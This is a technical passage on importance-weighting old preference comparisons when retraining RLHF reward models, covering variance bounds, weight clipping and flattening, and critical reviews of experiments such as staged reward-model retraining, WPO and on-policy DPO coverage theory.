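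The proof starts from the ordinary bound for unweighted data. Multiplying a loss by a weight of up to $W$ makes its largest possible value $W$ times as large and its sensitivity to the scores up to $W$ times as large. The whole bound therefore grows in proportion to the largest weight. If $W$ doubles, a developer needs four times as many comparisons to keep the second term's contribution the same.

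With a fixed $W$, the bound shrinks to zero as $N$ grows, provided that the complexity term does too. The weighted estimate is therefore consistent, but the bound is of little use at realistic sample sizes. With scores between −5 and 5 (so $C_l$ is about 10), 100,000 comparisons and 95 percent confidence, the second term alone exceeds 0.69, the loss from guessing, once $W$ exceeds 8. The bound is also pessimistic because it allows for any comparison having the largest weight. If the weights average 1, their mean square is at most $W$, so the effective sample size is at least $N/W$, but the bound corresponds to a sample size of $N/W^2$.

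### Limiting the largest weights

Most remedies accept some bias in exchange for less variance. The most direct is clipping, which replaces $w$ by $\min(w,C)$. The expected loss then becomes

$$\mathbb E_\mu[\min(w,C)\,l]=L_\pi-\mathbb E_\mu[\max(w-C,0)\,l],$$

where $l$ is the loss on a comparison. The missing part comes from the pairs that became most common relative to the old data. In the normal model at 1 nat, a cap of 10 raises the worth of 100,000 comparisons from 1,800 to about 15,000, but removes 28 percent of the total weight.

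Han and Hu list two variants from policy training. Masking sets weights outside a chosen range to zero. In the toy case, an upper limit of 3 would discard every comparison of B with C. Clipping on both sides keeps weights between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, so it also raises the smallest weights and retains pairs that the new policy would rarely produce.

Self-normalization divides the weighted loss by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$. This steadies the estimate of the loss, with a bias of approximately

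$$-\frac1n\,\mathbb E_\mu\big[w^2(l-L_\pi)\big],$$

which vanishes as $n$ grows. For fitting a reward model it achieves less than it seems to. Dividing the whole dataset's loss by one constant leaves the best-fitting scores unchanged. If the software instead normalizes within each small training batch, the fit does change, and the bias depends on the batch size and not on the size of the dataset. With one comparison per batch, every normalized weight is 1 and the correction disappears.

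A smoother limit comes from comparing the target with a mixture of both distributions. If the mixture has a share $\alpha$ of the old policy's pairs and $1-\alpha$ of the new policy's, the weight is

$$w_\alpha=\frac{w}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)w}\le\frac{1}{1-\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha=0.9$, no weight can exceed 10. These weights would be exact for data drawn from the mixture, such as comparisons pooled from two checkpoints. They are biased for data from the old policy alone, because they underweight the pairs characteristic of the new policy.

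### Flattening by an exponent

Flattening replaces each weight $w$ with $w^\eta$, where $\eta$ ranges from 0 (no correction) to 1 (full correction). In the normal model, this reduces the mean squared weight, after rescaling the weights to average 1, from $e^{4K}$ to $e^{4K\eta^2}$. When $K$ is 1 nat and $\eta$ is 0.5, 100,000 weighted comparisons give about the same precision as 37,000 unweighted ones.

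The bias has a clear interpretation. Within each prompt, the flattened weights are correct for an intermediate policy,

$$\pi_\eta(y\mid x)\propto\mu(y\mid x)^{1-\eta}\,\pi(y\mid x)^{\eta},$$

though they also shift the balance between prompts. If the target is the KL-penalised optimum and the sampling policy is its reference, $\pi_\eta$ is the optimum for a penalty of $\beta/\eta$. An exponent of 0.5 corrects the data for a policy trained with twice the penalty.

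The toy example shows how the remedies affect the old comparisons. The last column gives the order of the fitted scores for the earlier example of cyclic preferences.

| Weights | A and B | A and C | B and C | Effective sample size | Fitted order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 22% | 11% | 100% | C, A, B |
| Exact | 11% | 22% | 67% | 24% | B, C, A |
| Clipped at 3 | 17% | 33% | 50% | 36% | B, C, A |
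| Mixture, $\alpha=0.5$ | 31.6% | 36.8% | 31.6% | 60% | C, B, A |
| Exponent 0.5 | 35.5% | 29.0% | 35.5% | 59% | A, B, C |

A partial correction does not always give an answer between the old and new ones. The exponent and the mixture each produce an order that neither policy's own comparisons would give, although the score gaps are small. Clipping at 3 keeps the right order here but gains less precision.

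For all their language-model experiments, Ackermann and colleagues chose an exponent of 0.001 together with a mixture share of $\alpha=0.9$. They say openly that this reintroduces some bias. With the exponent alone, a log-ratio of 100 nats becomes a weight of

$$e^{0.001\times100}=e^{0.1}\approx1.1.$$

A pair that the new policy is $e^{100}$ times more likely to produce therefore counts only about 10 percent more than a pair equally likely under both. Adding the mixture shrinks this difference further, because no weight can then exceed $10^{0.001}$, or about 1.002. A log-ratio of −100 nats gives a weight of about 0.90. The data are almost unweighted, so the consistency guarantee for the exact weights gives little assurance about a reward model trained this way. Flattening the weights does remove nearly all the variance, which matters because Ackermann and colleagues plot training runs on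 a scale that extends to 80 nats.

### Length normalization

Taking the geometric mean of a response's token ratios is flattening with an exponent that depends on the length:

$$\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/T}=\exp\left(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right).$$

Normalizing the ratio by length keeps the weights in a manageable range for long text, but the same change in a response's probability then affects the weight less in longer responses. If a response has become $e^{10}$ times more likely, its normalized ratio is 1.22 at 50 tokens and 1.02 at 500. The weights generally match neither the target policy nor one of the intermediate policies $\pi_\eta$. If length also affects annotators' choices, this mismatch can distort the learned scores.

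Ackermann and colleagues liken their exponent of 0.001 to a geometric mean over the 106 tokens of their chatbot responses, and suggest this as a guideline. But a geometric mean over 106 tokens has an exponent of 1/106, or about 0.009. That exponent turns a log-ratio of 100 nats into a weight of 2.6, compared with 1.1 for theirs, so their setting flattens the weights much more than the guideline implies.

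### Token-level weights

Methods for training policies often avoid the product of token ratios by multiplying each token's part of the gradient by that token's ratio alone. Han and Hu show that these weights correct the choice of the next token, but the text before it still follows the old policy's distribution. The result is the gradient of a substitute objective that approximates the true one when the two policies are close.

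A reward model has only one label and one loss for a whole pair, so there are no separate token losses to weight. One could still build a pair weight from token ratios. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, relate the token-level objectives to the approximation

$$\prod_t r_t=\exp\Big(\sum_t\log r_t\Big)\approx1+\sum_t\log r_t,$$

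where $r_t$ is a token's ratio. It works only if the sum is small. For a pair with 600 tokens in total and a log-ratio of 0.01 per token, the exact weight is 403 and the approximation gives 7. At −0.01 per token the exact weight is 0.002 and the approximation gives −5, which would reward the model for getting the comparison wrong.

Song and colleagues offer some evidence that variance can be a bigger problem than bias. Their model answers a question, receives a written critique and revises its answer. They then train it to write the revised answer without seeing the critique. To correct for the missing critique, each token can be weighted by the ratio of its probability without the critique to its probability with it. Training was more stable and the final results were better when they dropped this ratio than when they used it in full or clipped it. They were training a policy, so they did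 not test pair weights for a reward model. But their result is discouraging for exact pair weights, which multiply the ratios for every token in both answers and so vary much more than a single token's ratio.

### Averaging over differences that don't affect the label

Some of the variation in the weights may have nothing to do with preferences. Suppose the old and new policies differ only in how often they use British spelling, which the old policy uses in 50 percent of its responses and the new policy in 90 percent, and that spelling doesn't affect annotators' preferences. The response ratio is 1.8 for responses with British spelling and 0.2 for the others, and the resulting pair weights reduce the effective sample size to 37 percent of the number of pairs collected.

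Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, avoid this cost by weighting a learned summary of the input. If $R(z)$ summarises the comparison $z$, the new weight is the average of the old weights among comparisons with the same summary:

$$\bar w(u)=\mathbb E_\mu[w(z)\mid R(z)=u],\qquad \mathbb E_\mu[\bar w^2]\le\mathbb E_\mu[w^2].$$

In the spelling example, a summary that omits spelling makes every weight 1. These weights add no bias to the expected loss if the label and the reward model both depend on the input only through the summary. Jiao and colleagues prove that, for a fixed summary of this kind and a predictor with a fixed number of parameters, the averaged weights can reduce the leading term of the expected excess loss.

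Their work concerns ordinary classification, and applying it to preference data poses a difficulty because they learn the summary from labelled source data, which here would be the old comparisons. The summary may omit a feature that rarely varied in the old responses, even if that feature decides which of the new policy's responses annotators prefer. The averaged weights would then not correct for the shift in that feature.

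### Can a flexible network ignore the weights?

Even exact weights with little variance may fail to change a highly flexible reward model. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2019) trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights changed the predictions early in training, but the effect faded with further passes through the data. After 1,000 passes, 82 percent of the differently weighted models, each a majority vote of nine runs, agreed on the label of an average test image. Among runs that differed only in their random starting point, 78 percent agreed. The effect also faded when they fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to recognise paraphrases.

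The logistic loss explains why. Once a network classifies a training example correctly by a margin $m$, the loss is approximately $e^{-m}$, and a weight changes it to

$$w\,e^{-m}=e^{-(m-\log w)}.$$

For a reward model, the margin is the winner's score minus the loser's. Weighting a comparison acts like subtracting a fixed amount from its margin. A weight of 6 subtracts 1.8, which matters at a margin of 2 but hardly at all at a margin of 200. If the network can fit every label, training can keep reducing the loss by widening all the margins, so the weights matter less and less.

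Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, prove that when a linear rule can separate the data, gradient descent on a linear model approaches the same boundary whatever the weights, as long as they are bounded. But the remaining difference shrinks only in proportion to $1/\log t$ after $t$ steps, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps, and the weights can still affect the boundary when training stops. If no linear rule can separate some of the data, the weights continue to determine the solution for that part.

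In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022) attribute the problem to the loss function and not to the network's flexibility. They replace the exponential tail with one that falls like $1/m^a$ for some positive $a$. A weight $w$ then has the same effect as dividing the margin by $w^{1/a}$, and this effect persists however large the margins become. Their loss gave up to 9 percentage points higher test accuracy than the weighted cross-entropy loss, the general form of the logistic loss. The drawback for reward models is that the logistic loss comes from the likelihood of the Bradley–Terry model, so with another loss the score gaps no longer directly estimate preference probabilities. In one theoretical setting, Wang and colleagues also found that the cube of the usual weight worked well. In the toy case this would raise the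 largest pair weight from 6 to 216.

Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameters, can also restore part of the weights' effect. They did not find this for dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports the same difference on the same image collection. Byrd and Lipton were uneasy about using L2 regularization this way because the strength of an unrelated penalty then determines how much the weights matter.

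Developers commonly train reward models for a single pass over the comparisons, which makes the problem much less likely. The network trains on each comparison before it has had a chance to memorise the label, so the weight multiplies a gradient that is still substantial. With exact weights, each step follows an unbiased estimate of the gradient for the new policy's loss. Noisy labels also help, because no set of scores can make the expected loss zero when annotators disagree about the same pair. But noise alone is not enough, because each pair of long responses usually appears only once, so a large network can memorise even contradictory preferences. Byrd and Lipton note that when they flipped 5 percent of the labels in their data, the network could still separate the finite training set.

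Recent work supports this emphasis on training time and model size. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) attributes the failure to the solution gradient descent converges to after long training. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies weighting in models with too few adjustable parameters to fit all the data, as when developers retrain only a network's last layer, and cites evidence that weights affect larger models less. Both papers study classification, so their results don't show how quickly the effect would fade in a reward model. If training continues for many passes, the weights are more likely to lose their effect in gold-model experiments than with human data, because Ackermann and colleagues, like Gao and colleagues before them, always label the response with the higher gold score as the winner. With one pass over human labels, the variance of the weights is the more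 likely obstacle.

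## Do reweighted preference data give better models in experiments?

Ackermann and colleagues flattened their weights so heavily that variance was no longer a problem. Their policies still beat standard training by more than ten percentage points on one task, but it is much less clear that the weights caused this gain.

### A small example with exact weights

The clearest evidence comes from a toy problem without language. A "response" is a point in a square, and its true reward is a bumpy function of its position. The starting policy is a normal distribution centred in the square. The reward model is misspecified by design, because it is a neural network with one hidden layer of four units, far too small to represent all the bumps.

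The first reward model ranked points near the centre well. As training moved the policy away from the centre, the model ranked pairs from the current policy less and less accurately, and the policy's true reward rose and then fell. Ackermann and colleagues therefore refitted the network to the original comparisons after every 200,000 samples, using exact pair weights. Each refitted network was more accurate around the current policy, and the policy came close to the optimum in three rounds, while standard training stalled.

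The weights very probably caused this improvement. Without them, refitting the same small network to the same comparisons should not make it more accurate in the policy's new location. But a point has only two coordinates, so its weight varies far less than the weight of a pair of long texts.

### The language experiments

In principle, the reward model should be retrained for every new version of the policy, but this takes too much compute for language models. Ackermann and colleagues instead trained in stages of 100,000 sampled responses. Between stages, they computed a weight for every original comparison, retrained the reward model with these weights, and made the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty. They changed the reference because the penalty is meant to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate, and they expected the retrained model to be accurate near the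 current policy. They also reset the optimizer and the value network, which predicts the reward a response will earn. The algorithm compares this prediction with the actual reward to determine whether the response was better or worse than expected.

The policies were open models from the Pythia and Qwen 2.5 families, and most runs trained them with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard RLHF algorithm. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts and answering short chatbot requests, with answers of at most 106 tokens. The team drew 278,496 pairs from each fine-tuned starting model and labelled them with an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the gold model preferred the policy's response to the dataset's reference response.

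| Task and policy | Starting model | DPO | Standard RLHF | Two stages | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 43.7 | 62.9 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | 31.6 | 76.1 | 80.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1 | 64.8 | 47.3 | 63.4 | 75.4 |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5 | 70.3 | 64.9 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.5 | 12.4 | 21.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
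| Chat, Qwen 1.5B | 39.3 | 67.6 | 66.1 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

The first row gives averages over three random seeds, with both methods using 300,000 sampled responses. The standard deviations are 2.7 points for standard training and 1.7 for three stages. The 10.7-point difference is nearly six times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Every other row comes from a single run. The chat gains of about 3 points are no larger than the usual differences between seeds. The 28-point gain for Pythia 2.8B is partly due to a poor baseline, since standard training did worse with that model than with the smaller Pythia 1B.

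More stages helped up to a point. In a single run with Pythia 1B, the win rate was 74.4 percent after four stages and 74.9 percent after five. Three stages took 653 minutes on eight GPUs, compared with 549 minutes for standard training. The responses were also slightly less varied than under standard training. Twenty chatbot answers to the same prompt fell into an average of 11.3 groups with distinct meanings, compared with 11.9.

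The gain did not depend on which gold model was used. When GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, supplied both the training labels and the final judgements, the win rate was 57.0 percent for standard training, 62.9 percent after two stages and 70.4 percent after three. The staged method also still beat PPO with fewer comparisons, although DPO and WPO did better when data were scarce.

Retraining the reward model more often gave worse policies, although the theory favours retraining as often as possible. Retraining every 10,000 samples did much worse than retraining every 100,000. Ackermann and colleagues suspect that the value network is the cause, because it is inaccurate for roughly the first 20,000 samples after each reset.

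### What produced the gain?

The staged method changes several things at once. To separate them, Ackermann and colleagues ran these variants on the summarization task with Pythia 1B and one seed:

| Method | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 59.6 |
| PPO with the value network and optimizer reset | 60.0 |
| PPO with the KL reference moved | 67.5 |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6 |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7 |

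Moving the reference while keeping the original reward model raised the win rate by 7.9 points. That is most of the gain from two stages (9.0 points) and about two thirds of the gain from three (12.1 points). Ackermann and colleagues note that ProRL, a concurrent method for long reinforcement-learning runs, moves the reference in the same way.

This leaves 1.1 points for two stages and 4.2 for three. The three-stage figure is the fairer comparison if the run with the moved reference was as long as the three-stage run. Both figures are small compared with the variation between runs. With the same weight settings, the two-stage method scored 68.6 percent in this test and 74.4 percent in another test on the same task.

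A looser KL penalty alone does not explain the results. Lowering the penalty's strength $\beta$ improved standard PPO, but no tested value matched the full method. But this test provides little evidence about whether the weights help, because the full method also retrains the reward model.

Retraining could help even without weights. A second reward model trained on the same comparisons can make somewhat different mistakes, for example because its output layer starts from different random values. By then the policy has learned over 100,000 samples to exploit the first model's mistakes, and the second model may not share all of them. A control run would retrain with every weight equal to 1 (a flattening exponent of zero), but neither the paper nor its appendices include one.

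The control matters because the weights were already so close to 1. According to the appendix, the language experiments mixed the two distributions first and then flattened the ratio, so no weight could exceed 1.002. With this order, a pair that has become $e^{200}$ times less likely still has a weight of 0.82. If the weights were spread evenly between 0.82 and 1, the effective sample size would be 99.7 percent of the number of comparisons. Flattening first would have allowed slightly more variation, with a weight of 1.09 for a pair that had become $e^{100}$ times more likely.

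Such weights correct the data for a policy very close to the starting one. If the current policy is at the KL-penalised optimum, an exponent of 0.001 corrects the data for a policy trained with a penalty 1,000 times as strong. In the normal model of log-ratios, if the current policy is 80 nats from the starting policy, that more heavily penalised policy is 0.00008 nats from it.

Ackermann and colleagues also varied the exponent, with two stages and usually without the mixture:

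| Exponent | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 74.3 |
| 0.003 | 70.0 |
| 0.01 | 74.3 |
| 0.03 | 72.2 |
| Standard PPO | 64.4 |

Adding the mixture at an exponent of 0.001 changed the result by only 0.1 points, and the results showed no trend as the exponent increased thirtyfold. We would expect this pattern if the weights had no effect and the rows differed only by chance, but it does not exclude a small benefit.

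Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gain to a reward model that is more accurate on the current policy's responses. As evidence, they note that every exponent they tried beat standard PPO, and that neither the reset nor the moved reference alone matched the full method. But the variants tested these two changes separately, so their combined effect is unknown. The experiments give good evidence for training in stages, especially for moving the reference, but only weak evidence that density ratios improve a language model's reward model.

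### Weights in the policy's own loss

Other researchers apply the weights to DPO's loss instead of a reward model's, and they correct for different mismatches. Win rates in the table are comparable only within a row because the opponents and judges differ between rows.

| Method | Mismatch between | Policy and data | DPO | Weighted DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WPO | Other models' responses and the current policy | Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 20.6 | 24.4 |
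| WPO | The same | Llama 3 8B, UltraFeedback | 28.2 | 33.8 |
| IS-DPO | The reference policy and the current policy | Llama 3.2 3B, HH-RLHF | 71.1 | 74.0 |
| IS-DPO | The same | Llama 3.2 3B, UltraFeedback | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| IW-DPO | Training data and conditions of use | Three simulated shifts | – | about 4% higher overall |

WPO, from 2024, weights each comparison by how typical its two responses are of the current policy, so its weights only imitate a density ratio. Its results above are averages over five seeds on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4-turbo judges a model's answers against GPT-4-turbo's own, with an adjustment for length. The gains of 3.8 and 5.6 points are much larger than the variation between seeds. Without the adjustment for the policy's confidence on each prompt, the Mistral win rate was 22.0 percent instead of 24.4. The weights also helped when Zhou and colleagues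 combined them with three other loss functions, although with one of them the length-adjusted win rate rose by only 0.4 points.

A further test casts doubt on importance weighting as the explanation for WPO's gains. Zhou and colleagues applied the weight of only one response in each pair. Weighting by the losing response worked about as well as the full method, even though a correction for the comparison distribution needs both weights. Weighting by the winning response usually did worse than plain DPO. A more likely explanation is that DPO lowers the probability of losing responses, which helps little when the policy would hardly ever write them anyway. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that WPO does not fully close the gap to training on the policy's own responses.

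Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, use the full pair weight with an upper limit. (Their printed formula takes the larger of the weight and the limit, but they describe taking the smaller.) They argue that near the start of training, one term of the DPO loss restrains the policy like a KL penalty, but only if the responses come from the current policy. In an example with four possible actions and a weak penalty, the unweighted term could push the policy in the opposite direction from a true KL penalty, while the weighted term stayed closely aligned with it.

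They tested the method on summaries with a gold reward model and three seeds. With $\beta=0.01$, most other methods peaked after 30 to 40 percent of the data and then got worse as the policy moved further from the reference. The weighted method kept improving or levelled off, and stayed about 30 nats from the reference. An exact correction should be useless at that distance, so this success needs another explanation.

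Nguyen and colleagues supply one themselves. During training, the average response ratio on their data fell. Its expected value would stay at 1 if the reference policy had full support and the responses were drawn from it, so the fall suggests that the dataset lacked the responses that had become more likely. As the weights shrink, the comparisons influence training less and less until it stops. Nguyen and colleagues call this an implicit form of early stopping. It can prevent overoptimization even if the old comparisons don't represent the new policy.

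The evidence from public datasets is more mixed. The method beat DPO by 2.9 points on HH-RLHF with GPT-4 as judge. On AlpacaEval 2 it scored 6.3 percent, compared with 6.9 percent for χ-PO, which uses a stronger penalty and no density-ratio weights. The responses in both datasets came from other models, so the reference policy's probabilities are the wrong denominator for an exact correction.

*Importance Weighting for Aligning Language Models Under Deployment Distribution Shift* (Lodkaew, Fang and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different problem, which is that the training data may differ from the conditions in which people will use the model, including in the prompts and the preferences themselves. Its method, IW-DPO, corrects for these differences using a small set of labelled comparisons from those conditions. It first reduces each comparison to one number (its DPO loss) or two (the rewards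 that the policy implies for the two responses), to avoid estimating a density ratio for whole texts.

In the simulated shifts, the training data mixed relevant and irrelevant comparisons, such as harmless and harmful answers, or questions about science and science fiction. The gains were smaller when the shift was between American and Indian cultural preferences, and performance fell as the shift became more severe. Lodkaew and colleagues assume that the training data cover every kind of data that appears in use, so their method can select relevant comparisons but cannot supply missing ones. It also does not track a policy that changes during training.

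### Adapting the reward model without density ratios

Labels are expensive, but unlabelled responses from the new policy are easy to generate, so several methods use them to adapt the reward model. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) presents DIAL, a method that trains the reward model to represent old and new text similarly. A second output, called a critic, learns to measure the distance between the model's internal representations of the two kinds of text. The underlying language model learns to reduce that distance while the reward output learns from the labelled comparisons.

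With a 2-billion-parameter model, average accuracy rose from 62.1 to 66.1 percent when the labels were in English and the test was in Korean, Thai or Chinese. It rose from 67.1 to 70.3 percent when the labels were on tidy text and the test was on untidy internet posts. In a harder case, the model learned from ratings of short arguments and scored full student essays. Its rank correlation with the true scores rose from 0.51 to 0.56, but a model trained on labelled essays reached 0.86.

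Wu and Choudhury bound the error on the new text by

$$\epsilon_{\text{new}}\le\epsilon_{\text{old}}+\tfrac{K}{2}\,W_1,$$

where $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance between the old and new text and $K$ limits how fast the reward can change. This can hold only if similar responses also receive similar preferences in both settings. A trained policy poses a further difficulty. If the representations of old and new responses had exactly the same distribution, their scores would too, and the reward model would rate the new policy no higher on average than the old one. A policy that has improved ought to score higher. DIAL suits a change of language better than a change in quality, and its experiments did not train a policy.

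Pseudo-labelling creates the missing labels automatically. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, Lang, Huang and Li (2024) sampled ten responses per prompt from the trained policy and grouped those with the same meaning. If the largest group was big enough, they took its highest-scoring response as the winner and a random response from another group as the loser. They then retrained the reward model on the real and synthetic comparisons and trained the policy again from the start. A second version trains the reward model to represent what two responses to the same prompt have in common, without adding labels.

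With human labels and human judges, a 7-billion-parameter policy trained with pseudo-labels won 57.4 percent of comparisons with an older OpenAI model, while PPO won 55.1 percent. The test set had 805 instructions, so each win rate has a standard error of about 1.8 points, and the difference could be due to chance. Lang and colleagues also took the PPO figure from earlier work instead of running PPO themselves. In Ackermann and colleagues' reimplementation, the method did worse than PPO in three of four settings. On summaries with Pythia 1B, it averaged 57.1 percent, with a standard deviation of 9.7 points over three seeds.

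The synthetic labels assume that the most common meaning is the best. This assumption is reasonable for a factual question with one answer, but much less so for advice or fiction. If training has given the policy a bad habit, responses in the largest group may show it, and the new labels would reward it.

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *MetaRM*, use meta-learning, which here means adjusting each training step on the old comparisons so that it also helps with new responses. They noticed that a reward model's scores for the policy's responses bunch together as training proceeds. Let $S(\theta)$ measure how widely the model spreads its scores for unlabelled new responses to the same prompt. Each step first moves the parameters towards a wider spread, then calculates the gradient of the ordinary loss on old comparisons at that point, and applies it to the original parameters:

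$$\theta'=\theta+\rho\,\nabla S(\theta),\qquad \theta_{\text{next}}=\theta-\alpha\,\nabla L(\theta').$$

To first order, $L(\theta')\approx L(\theta)+\rho\,\nabla L\cdot\nabla S$. When the second term is lower, fitting the old comparisons better also separates the new responses more.

Dou and colleagues ran their experiments with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and human preference data. Human judges compared the policy after each round with the starting model. On helpfulness, the policy won 44, 65, 69 and 65 percent of comparisons over four rounds. On summaries, its win rate peaked at 77 percent in the fourth round and fell to 69 percent in the fifth. The policy from the best round also beat ordinary PPO, winning 67 percent of comparisons and losing 5 percent on helpfulness, and winning 54 percent and losing 27 percent on summaries. But they picked the best of several rounds for this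 comparison, so some of the advantage may come from that choice and from the additional training.

Spreading the scores more widely does not necessarily make them more accurate. $S(\theta)$ does not indicate which new response is better, so that information has to come from the old comparisons. Some scores may also be correctly close together, because a sharpened policy tends to write responses of similar quality.

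### Few human judges and small models

Most of these experiments rely on AI judges, and all of them use policies that are small by current standards:

| Experiments | Largest policy | Training labels | Final judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ackermann and colleagues | 6.9B | Gold reward model, GPT-4.1 nano | The same models |
| Zhou and colleagues | 9B | AI models | GPT-4 models |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 3B | Gold reward model, people, AI models | Reward models, GPT-4 |
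| Lang and colleagues | 7B | People, simulated annotators | People, simulated annotators |
| Dou and colleagues | 7B | People | People, GPT-4 |

The two teams that used human judges did not use density ratios. The main evidence for reweighting a reward model comes from a single gold model, so it doesn't cover disagreement between people, which is where weights might help most.

### Why a more accurate reward model may not give a better policy

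Even if reweighting makes a reward model more accurate on the current policy's pairs, the policy trained with that model may not improve. Pairwise accuracy counts every wrongly ranked pair equally, but *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that an error's effect depends on the policy and on how training uses the score. Some errors slow training or lead it to bad responses, some have almost no effect, and a few help.

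In the simplest version of their analysis, each response has its own adjustable logit, the number that determines its probability. Policy-gradient training changes the logit of $y$ at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big),$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's current average score. A common response of middling quality can therefore rise as fast as a rare excellent one. With true scores of 0, 1 and 2, the old toy policy has an average of 0.5. B's logit rises at $0.3\times0.5=0.15$ and C's at $0.1\times1.5=0.15$, although C is better.

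If the reward model wrongly gives B a score of 0, the same as A, it no longer ranks all three pairs correctly, but B's logit falls from the start while C's rises at 0.18. In a numerical solution without a KL penalty, the policy reaches a 90 percent probability of C in about two thirds of the time it needs with the correct scores. The true reward rises more slowly at first than it does with the correct scores, but later becomes higher. Shang and colleagues prove that a policy's shift toward mediocre responses can delay training for an arbitrarily long time.

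The opposite error, overrating a common mediocre response, can slow training even if the reward model still ranks the best response first. Errors on responses that the starting policy almost never writes have little effect at first, because each error's influence is scaled by the response's probability. This guarantee holds only for a limited amount of training, and longer training requires those responses to be rarer. It therefore doesn't rule out overoptimization, in which long training makes once-rare responses common. Pair weights make errors on responses that have become common count more in the reward model's loss, but the weighted loss still doesn't distinguish errors that harm the policy's training from errors that help it.

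Shang and colleagues also designed versions of pairwise accuracy that account for how harmful each error is. In experiments with Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, these measures usually correlated more strongly with the trained policy's quality than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

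## When are fresh comparisons better than reweighted ones?

A pair weight multiplies the loss on an existing comparison, so if the old dataset has no comparisons of some kind, only new labels can supply the information. Suppose one in 10,000 of the old policy's responses is of a certain kind, and training raises that share to one half. The exact weight for a pair of two such responses is $(0.5/0.0001)^2$, or 25 million, but the chance that 100,000 old comparisons include even one such pair is about 0.1 percent. Among 1,000 fresh comparisons, about 250 would be pairs of this kind.

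The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) lists this as a general limit of offline preference data, which may miss failures that arise only in the model's own output. Fresh labels also reflect current conditions, such as new instructions to annotators. Relabelling the old pairs under those instructions would correct the labels but not add the missing responses.

Developers collected comparisons in repeated rounds before this theory existed. In 2019, Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on human comparisons, and in some runs they kept gathering labels during training because the policy could move far from its starting point. They found continuous collection hard to manage and favoured batches. In 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic described updating their reward models and policies about once a week with new human feedback.

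### Why each round can make the next more informative

In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) explain why a fresh comparison can be much more useful than another old one. They study DPO run in rounds. In each round, the current policy writes two responses per prompt, an annotator compares them, and DPO fits a new policy to that batch alone. The reference policy is always the starting policy $\pi_0$.

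They assume that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the policy has the form

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(\theta^\top\phi(x,y)\big),$$

where some $\theta^*$ within a distance $R$ of the start gives exactly the optimal policy $\pi^*$. The model is therefore linear and well-specified, and the choice of sampling policy affects only the precision of the fit. Let $V(\pi)$ be the covariance matrix of the features of $\pi$'s responses to the same prompt. The coverage constant of a policy $\pi$ is the smallest $C$ for which

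$$V(\pi^*)\preceq C\,V(\pi).$$

A constant of 100 means that in some direction the policy's responses vary 100 times less than the optimal policy's do, so its comparisons contain little evidence about that direction. Write $C(r)$ for the worst constant among policies within a distance $r$ of the optimum. If round $k$ starts within $r_k$ of the optimum and collects $n$ comparisons, the next policy is, with high probability, within $r_{k+1}$, where

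$$r_{k+1}^2\approx\frac{c\,C(r_k)}{n}$$

and $c$ collects the constants and a logarithmic term. A smaller distance means better coverage, which makes the next batch more informative and reduces the distance again.

For a numerical example, take $c=1$, $R=3$ and $C(r)=e^{2r}$, which is a cautious upper bound that always holds. Treating these bounds as exact, batches of 180 comparisons give the following distances from the optimum:

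| Comparisons so far | Fresh batch each round | All from the starting policy |
|---|---|---|
| 180 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 360 | 0.33 | 1.06 |
| 540 | 0.10 | 0.86 |
| 900 | 0.08 | 0.67 |

It would take more than 60,000 comparisons from the starting policy to get as close as five fresh batches do. But fresh batches stop improving the result at about 0.08, because each fit uses only 180 labels. Greater precision requires a larger batch, even with ideal coverage.

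The theorem has the same two parts. To get within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, and apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the two approaches need

$$n_{\text{offline}}\gtrsim\frac{C(R)}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad n_{\text{on-policy}}\approx\max\left\{\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\;C(R)\log\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right\}.$$

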